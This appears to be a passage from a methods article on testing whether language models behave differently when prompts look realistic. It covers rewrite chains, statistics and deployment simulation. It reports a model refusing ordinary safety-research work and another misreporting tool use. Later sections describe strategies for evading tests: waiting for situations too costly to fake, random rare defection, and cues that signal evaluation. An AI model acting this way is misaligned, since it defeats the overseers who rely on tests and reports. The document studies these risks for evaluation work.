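If the ends of a chain differ and the tester wants to know where the change happens, it isn't necessary to run every version. An adaptive search works as follows:

1. Run the first, last and middle versions on the same prompts.
2. Find the half in which the behaviour changes more, and run the version in the middle of that half.
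3. Keep dividing the interval with the larger change until the interval is a single step, or until the change in it is too small to detect.
4. Run the versions on either side of the suspected step, and a test-style control, on fresh source prompts.

Consider an invented chain with 16 steps, in which the refusal rate drops sharply between versions 10 and 11.

| Round | Version run | Refusal rate | Interval with the largest change |
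|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 8 and 16 | 80%, 79% and 58% | 8 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 59% | 8 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 80% | 10 to 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 60% | 10 to 11 |

The search runs six versions instead of 17, so 300 prompts produce 1,800 answers instead of 5,100. Each doubling of the number of steps adds only one version to the search. The drop stays near 20 points as the interval shrinks, so the later rounds need no more prompts than the first.

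On 300 fresh prompts, the refusal rate might be 79% at version 10 and 62% at version 11, a drop of 17 points instead of the earlier 20. Some shrinkage is normal, because the search picks the intervals with the largest measured changes, and those are partly due to chance error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, saw this in a study of how harmful training data changes a model's behaviour. Kaplan selected one kind of good behaviour for further study because it had dropped by about 18 points in a preliminary run. On new questions, the drop was 12 points.

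Kaplan's main experiment also shows why a search should start with large steps and then narrow. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. The first round compared 0% with 100% and found the 12-point drop. The second covered shares from 1% to 75% and found no detectable change. The third tried 90%, 95% and 99%, and found drops of 9 to 14 points. Kaplan changed the training data and kept the questions the same, but choosing where to measure is a similar problem.

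When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning, the change became gradual, with drops of about 5 points at 25% harmful data, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. A sharp change found in one configuration may therefore not occur in another.

The search can't isolate one step if the change is gradual. If the same 22-point fall were spread evenly over all 16 steps, the first halving would leave 11 points, the second 5.5 and the third 2.75. With 300 prompts and 10% flips, 2.75 points would be too small to detect, so the tester would have to stop after the second halving. The tester would still have learned something useful, that no single step is responsible.

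The search can also miss a dip. If the refusal rate is 80% at versions 0, 8 and 16 but 65% at version 4, the first round shows no change to investigate. Running versions 4 and 12 in the first round as well makes this less likely. A high flip rate between two versions with the same average is another reason to test the versions between them.

The model's responses may also change abruptly, but at a different version for each prompt. The model might stop refusing one prompt at version 3 and another at version 13, so the average refusal rate falls smoothly even though each prompt has a sharp break. This is plausible for test recognition, because the probabilities models give for being tested tend to cluster at a high and a low level. The tester can search for each prompt's break separately, but needs several answers to each version to tell a real break from random variation.

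### Repeated answers and related prompts

Asking a model to answer the same prompt several times reduces the noise from its own randomness. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives a formula for how much this helps. With K answers to each version of a prompt, the variance of the difference is

V = ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K,

where ω² is the variance of the true changes from prompt to prompt, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of a model's answers to a given prompt in the two versions. More answers reduce only the second part.

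Suppose 20% of prompts flip between two versions and 8% flip when the model answers the same text twice. Then the random part of V is about 0.08 and ω² is about 0.12. Collecting five answers per prompt reduces V by about a third, from 0.20 to 0.136. Spreading the same total number of answers over five times as many prompts would reduce the variance of the estimated change by 80%. Repeated answers make most sense when good source prompts are scarce or when checking rewrites costs more than running the model.

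Lowering the model's temperature to remove the randomness is not a good alternative. Miller points out that this changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variation between prompts. A tester who wants to predict behaviour in deployment should use the deployed model's settings.

Different rewrites of one source prompt aren't independent either. If 300 source prompts each have six user-style rewrites, the test has 1,800 comparisons but only 300 independent prompts. Kaplan used 30 questions with six paraphrases each and found that the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At that rate, the 1,800 comparisons would be only as precise as 600 independent ones. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

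A tester can resample whole source prompts to get confidence intervals that account for the grouping of versions and answers under each prompt. Each resample draws 300 source prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and includes all their versions and answers. The tester recalculates the changes for several thousand resamples and takes the intervals from the spread of the results. If many prompts in a benchmark came from one template, the tester should resample templates instead.

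To check the noise estimate, Kaplan had each trained model answer every question in two separate runs. On the main measure, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Results for the same model also varied by up to 3 points between server sessions. This variation can exceed the 2-point margin in the example above, so a tester should run all versions in the same session where possible, in mixed order.

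Kaplan also found that the model scoring the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the variability. A tester with similar results should spend extra money on more prompts rather than a better scoring model. Dropping prompts that are unlikely to flip can also save money, as Kübler and colleagues recommend for detecting a loss of accuracy. For a chain, the tester has to use separate pilot data to choose which prompts to drop, and still count the dropped prompts when reporting the refusal rate, since leaving them out makes every change look larger.

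### When an event never occurs

The formulas above don't work for behaviour that never appears in the test. If no prompt flips, they give an estimated standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate is exact.

If harmful answers occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The correct upper limit is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all answers are harmless, the limit is therefore about 1% for 300 prompts and 0.1% for 3,000. Kaur's limit of 0.57% for 520 prompts comes from the same calculation.

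The rule also applies to flips. If none of 300 prompts flips across a step, then with 95% confidence the flip rate is at most 1%, and the refusal rate can't have changed by more than that. To keep 95% confidence across five such steps combined, the tester allows a 1% risk of error at each, which raises the limit to 4.6/n, or 1.5 points per step and 7.7 in total. If no prompt flips between the first and last versions, comparing them directly gives a limit of 1 point.

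Repeated answers to the same prompt don't count as new prompts. If each prompt always gets the same kind of answer, 100 prompts answered ten times each give a limit of 3/100, not 3/1,000.

### The behavioural shift audit

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a modified model's behavior differs from the original's by more than a chosen tolerance, ε. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

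The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and uses a small neural network, trained on earlier answers, to bet that the two models' scores differ. The auditor divides the return on each bet by e^ε to allow for differences of up to ε, and reports a change if the stake reaches 20. If the models differ by no more than ε, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This guarantee holds however often the auditor checks, so the test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. With an ordinary test, stopping at the first significant result would raise the rate of false alarms.

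The tolerance, ε, refers to the largest difference that a network of the permitted kind can find between the two sets of scores, and it isn't in percentage points. The difference can include a change in the scores' spread as well as their average. Richter and colleagues based ε on changes they considered acceptable. In a toxicity audit, they measured a distance of 0.0038 between Llama3-8B-Instruct and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five retrained versions of the model in every repetition, but it detected fewer as they raised ε.

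A second audit based the acceptable change, ε, on the effect of a prompt change. Adding worked examples to a translation prompt moved Llama3's scores by a distance of 0.0072. With ε set to that value, the test detected a difference between Llama3 and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates better, in nearly all repetitions after only 100 samples.

A tester could adapt this method to a chain by comparing one model's answers to two versions of the prompts. The distance between version 0 and a test-style control would be a natural choice for ε, so that the test detects only changes larger than paraphrase noise. The betting argument still holds when both sets of scores come from the same model, but Richter and colleagues built and tested the method only for comparing models.

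The audit can't certify that a step is small. Its null hypothesis is that the change is at most ε, so it can only provide evidence that the change is larger. If it finds no such evidence, the change may be small or the auditor may have used too few prompts. An equivalence test can provide evidence that a change is small, because its null hypothesis is that the change is large. Richter and colleagues also warn that the audit isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts don't trigger.

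### Spacing steps by their effect

A similar spacing problem arises in sequential Monte Carlo, a method that draws samples from a complicated distribution by moving through a series of easier ones. After each move, samples that fit the new distribution better receive more weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. A common rule chooses each distribution so that the effective sample size falls by a fixed fraction, which makes the steps short where the distribution changes quickly and long where it changes slowly.

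Testers can't apply this rule directly to prompts, because nobody can calculate the probability of every possible message. They could adapt it by making the steps equal in their effect on the model rather than in the amount of text they change. In a pilot, a tester would measure how many more prompts flip at each step than under that step's test-style control. If the excess is 1, 1, 8 and 2 points over four steps, the tester could merge the first two steps and split the third into several.

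This works only if the tester can divide the edit. For example, the switch from third person to first person has no intermediate form. If that switch alone changes the refusal rate by 15 points, adding more steps won't bring the change within a 2-point margin, and the tester has to report it as a jump.

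## What separates the last rewrite from real deployment

Even if version k reads exactly like a user's message, the model still receives it in a test. The final gap is the remaining difference between version k and real deployment, and adding more rewrites doesn't measure it.

### What rewording leaves untouched

Rewriting a set of safety prompts keeps the original mix of subjects, which may differ from the mix in real use. Suppose half the prompts ask about weapons and half about fraud, and the model helps with 10% of the weapons prompts and 2% of the fraud prompts, or 6% overall. If fraud makes up 99% of such requests in real use, the overall rate there is about 2.1%. A tester who knows the real proportions can close this part of the gap fairly easily by reweighting the results.

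Conversation history is harder to supply. A model may respond differently to a request that follows twenty friendly messages than to the same request sent alone. Agents also use tools and live data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, many of which read or change something outside the conversation. In deployment, those changes have real consequences, such as the loss of someone's file.

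Deployment also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of this.

### Recognition caused by the task

The UK AI Security Institute's case study shows how to separate two things that can still help a model recognise a test after rewriting, the environment and the task. Souly and colleagues compared three sets of coding sessions. The first came from institute staff using Claude Code. For the second, a language model summarised the tasks in those sessions, and the researchers reran them with a simulated user and simulated tools. The third used the same simulation for tasks that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. The first two sets differ in their environment, and the last two differ in their tasks.

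Models could barely tell the first two sets apart but still picked out the sabotage tasks. Their explanations often described these tasks as more sensitive and higher-stakes than the real sessions.

The comparison has two weaknesses. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judging model produced its own simulated sessions, so the sets also differed in which model wrote the replies. The institute's staff study AI safety, so their everyday requests may look more like tests than other people's do.

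A tester with a chain of rewrites can use the same design by applying those rewrites to ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones. If the ordinary requests then pass for real user messages and the dangerous ones don't, the remaining suspicion that the dangerous prompts are tests comes from the task they ask for.

Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion may not matter. If the same tasks are just as common in deployment, the model will be just as suspicious there, and the test will still predict its behaviour. As anecdotal support, they report that Sonnet 4.5, which often refused to help with safety research in the simulation, also twice refused to help with their actual work. One of those requests was only to format text describing test scenarios. But the argument fails if the model can find out in deployment that the situation is real.

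### Why a test has to be safe

A tester who doesn't yet trust a model has to limit the damage it could do during the test. A useful deployment can't be as restricted, because an assistant that can't send an email or change a file is no use for most office work. The two settings therefore always differ in what the model's actions can cause, however natural the prompt looks. A capable model disposed to misbehave could look for this difference. It would need to recognise only some dangerous settings that offered a good opportunity, even if it couldn't classify every setting correctly.

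How much the lack of consequences matters depends on the kind of test. In a single-message test, the conversation ends after the model answers, so nothing in the text shows whether anyone acts on the answer. An agent can investigate by contacting an outside server or checking whether a change it made an hour ago has had the expected effect.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that convincing tests are possible in principle, because a model sees only a sequence of tokens. A tester can reproduce the sequence that the model would see in the deployment they are worried about, or write one that is about as realistic. This is a good reply for single messages. For an agent, the sequence depends on what the agent does, so the tester needs a realistic response ready for every action it might take.

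The need for safety also makes it hard to measure whether a model can tell a test from real deployment. If a tester compared its behaviour in a pretend test and a pretend deployment, both would still be tests, and a model that realised this would behave well in both.

### Waiting for a situation nobody could fake

A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers don't want, could also pass a safety test without recognising it as a test. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* defines deployment awareness as a model's ability to recognise that it is not being tested and that its actions matter. A misaligned model with this ability could behave well by default and misbehave only when it was confident that the situation was real. In the essay's example, a model becomes this confident in 1% of high-stakes situations, perhaps because they contain details that would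 be very hard to invent. It would pass every test, though it would also miss most of its opportunities to misbehave.

According to *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, a model wouldn't need proof that its situation is real. It would only have to estimate how much effort a fake would have taken and whether the likely evaluators would make that effort. Suppose 1% of a model's interactions are tests, and it is working on a large company's systems with years of consistent records. If this happens in 1 in 1,000 real interactions but only 1 in 1,000,000 tests, the odds are 99,000 to 1 that the situation is real.

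A model that is careful unless it is convinced a conversation is real would be careful on every version in a chain of rewrites. Its refusal rates would stay flat from version 0 to version k, and its behaviour would change only on prompts more realistic than the last version. A flat trend, even over the last few steps, would therefore not be reassuring. A larger test would help only a little, because the most convincing of a billion real conversations is probably far more convincing than anything in a test of a few thousand.

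The essay on deployment awareness also describes a strategy in which the model misbehaves at random in 1 of every 10,000 interactions, without needing to recognize whether it is being tested or deployed. Such a model has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test prompts without a failure, but it will misbehave about 100 times in every million real interactions. In a chain of 11 versions with 300 prompts each, it would still have a 72% chance of never misbehaving across all 3,300 answers.

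### Two policies that look the same in a test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy simulation. An agent has to cross a 10 × 10 grid without stepping in lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the safe bridge. In deployment, only half the layouts have guardrails, but the lava is just as deadly. One policy always avoids the lava. The other counts the guardrails and, if there are too few, takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Santos-Grueiro ran each policy 100,000 times in each setting.

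| Policy | Failures in the test | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava only when there are enough guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The two policies' test results differ by one failure, 9 compared with 8, but in deployment the second policy fails almost half the time. Santos-Grueiro designed both policies, so the simulation shows that such a pair can exist but not how likely training is to produce one. An agent could also fail this way without planning to, if it had only learned to navigate by the guardrails and they were then absent. The test couldn't distinguish that agent from one that was deliberately taking shortcuts.

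A chain would expose the second policy if one of its steps removed the guardrails. Layouts without guardrails are only half of the total, so the policy must fail in nearly all of them, and testing a handful would be enough.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a real model, the small open Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to output a "refuse" label when the system prompt signalled an evaluation and a "comply" label when it signalled deployment. The model gave the correct label every time on new user requests with the original system prompts, but this behaviour broke down when the system prompts were paraphrased. In 1,440 cases with a paraphrased deployment prompt, the model gave the "comply" label once and the "refuse" label 501 times, and the other 938 answers contained no valid label.

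Version k might never trigger a behaviour that depends on the exact wording of the real system prompt, even if it imitates that prompt closely. The simplest precaution is to use the actual product's system prompt unchanged.

### How much the model would have to do

The waiting strategy requires a capable model with a stable goal. The model has to understand that tests come before deployment, predict that it will later get opportunities it can recognise, and reach the same plan in separate conversations that it doesn't remember. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* explicitly assumes a model at least as competent as a smart human expert with modern technology. A model could also misjudge the cost of a fake because it can't be sure what year it is. A situation too expensive for any tester to build in 2026 might be cheap to build in 2032.

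Models can already do some of the necessary reasoning. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* reports that when Claude, GPT and Gemini models were asked in May 2026 how they would act if they were misaligned, they volunteered that they might fail to recognise some tests and should therefore be cautious. Describing a strategy is much easier than carrying it out unnoticed, especially when developers can read the model's reasoning. But the essay argues that a model might find opportunities to reason unobserved, or that training might produce the same cautious behaviour without any explicit plan. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations must account for such behaviour to remain informative about deployment.

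A model with no goals to hide can still refuse a formal request and accept a casual one simply because its training data contained more refusals of formal requests. Testing with a chain of rewrites can reveal this kind of failure, and the finding remains useful even if some models might behave strategically. But that possibility means that unchanged behaviour across the chain is only weak evidence against strategic misbehaviour.

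### Human red teams as an upper bound

One proposal is to estimate how well a model of roughly expert human ability could tell a test from a deployment by putting trusted people in its place. Some work in a copy of the test, and others work in a setting with the same real powers as a deployment, where they can run code, submit jobs to a computing cluster and use the internet. Each person tries to work out which setting they are in.

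Language models can infer a surprising amount about where a text came from, so the testers also fine-tune the untrusted model to classify transcripts of the people's work. This is safe because the model takes no actions. If neither the people nor the classifier can tell the two settings apart, an expert-level model probably can't either.

That conclusion requires the red team to be at least as good as the model at finding and interpreting clues, and to be in a similar enough situation. Some differences only make the estimate more conservative. The red team may notice that a simulated user replies too quickly, or that a software package went out of date after the model's training ended. The model might miss both clues, so a red team that has them should do better.

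The proposal's main gap is that the classifier sees only what people chose to look at. A model might use its skill at reading text to decide where to look next, but there is no strong evidence on whether current models can do this. The method is also expensive, and its supporters don't expect it to work for models well beyond human ability. Even a successful result rules out only one strategy, telling safe settings from dangerous ones. The model could still misbehave at random, or wait for a situation more convincing than any the red team saw.

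A tester can start with the checks that take the least work. For a chain of rewrites, the first is to train a classifier on text alone to separate version k from real messages about the same subjects. If it succeeds, version k isn't realistic enough, but failure would be only weak evidence that version k is realistic. For agents, the tester can next collect transcripts from a model already on the market, which adds little risk, and pay for a human red team only if a classifier can't separate those transcripts either.

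### Starting from real conversations

Testers can avoid much of the work of imitating real traffic by starting with real conversations. In deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, the tester samples recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Graders count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and testers use the counts to forecast how often each kind will occur once the new model is released. After release, the same graders check the forecasts against real traffic.

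OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 messages when the true number is 10.

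Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The large differences between categories probably explain much of this correlation. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, but gave unsafe answers about self-harm in only about 4. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation, which was better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average.

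The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, which should have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation's software and the real product's. Without those differences, the largest error would have been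 a factor of about 2.5. If this is typical, a tester could match users' messages perfectly and still get a bad forecast because the surrounding software differs from the product's.

### Recognition in replayed traffic

Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised traditional tests and real traffic.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the conversation a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
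| States in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The range in the second row covers only alignment tests because the researchers found no such statements in capability tests. For simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic, and the rate on the first measure was 5.1%. No published rewriting experiment on safety tests has come that close. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

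The comparison was easy in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A new model would be given an older model's replies as if they were its own, and might detect that they differ from what it would have written.

Testing agents also requires simulated tools, because an untested model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A second GPT-5.4 system then tried to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these materials and 49.5% of the time when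 it had all of them, about the same as guessing.

This is good evidence that a safe environment can look real to a current model. A more capable model might detect more, and the comparison covered only the last turn of each session.

### Using replayed traffic as an anchor

Replayed traffic could be used to measure the gap between the last rewrite and real deployment. A tester with access to logs would find real requests on the same subjects as the test prompts, run the model on them with the same settings and scoring rule as version k, and compare refusal and recognition rates. The difference would estimate the part of the gap that comes from users' messages. To supply the missing history, the tester could also replace the user's last message in a real conversation with a version k request, though this works only if the request follows plausibly from what came before. No known published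 study has combined replayed traffic with a chain of rewrites.

Finding enough dangerous requests from real users is difficult. Suppose a model refuses 66% of the version k prompts and 60% of 50 matching requests from real users. The margin of error on the second figure is about 14 points either way, so the tester can't tell whether the two refusal rates really differ.

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and many dangerous requests are much rarer than that. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The study also left out business customers, API users and conversations with attached files, where some kinds of misuse may be more common. Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will make only after a new model has new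 abilities.

For future work, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. This would help with requests that are rare but present in the logs, but testers still have to write their own prompts for requests that are absent. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement. Testers who combined the two could use the replayed traffic to check whether rewritten prompts predict real behaviour on common subjects, but they would have to assume that the result also applies to rare, dangerous ones.

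Testers outside the company can use public conversations instead, but the results are less accurate. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts of which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When a rewriting style becomes a clue

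Publishing a chain of rewrites could make it less useful. If the rewritten prompts, or a description of how to make them, enter the training data of later models, those models may learn to associate the style with tests. This risk is especially high when a single language model writes all the rewrites, because they share patterns that real users' prompts don't, such as always misspelling the same few words.

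No known published study has shown this happening with a rewriting style, but there is evidence that a similar process is possible. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers deliberately created a model that recognises tests. They first trained it on documents stating that it uses type hints (Python annotations) during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means it is being tested. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. The paper reports that the finished model wrote them more often in evaluation than in deployment. Because the second stage trained the behaviour directly, the result doesn't show that reading about a cue would be enough on its own.

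Training on the rewrites would be riskier than publishing them. Hobbhahn said in his talk that, as he understood it, Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests came mostly from alignment training. If a developer used rewritten prompts to teach a model to refuse, the model could end up behaving well on messages in that style but no better than before on real ones.

A tester can keep the final rewrites private and make new ones for each model, using recent traffic and a different rewriting model. To check for leakage, the tester can also run the published rewrites alongside new rewrites of the same source prompts, matched for style and meaning. If an older model recognises both sets as tests equally often but a newer one recognises the published set more often, the published rewrites have probably become a clue.
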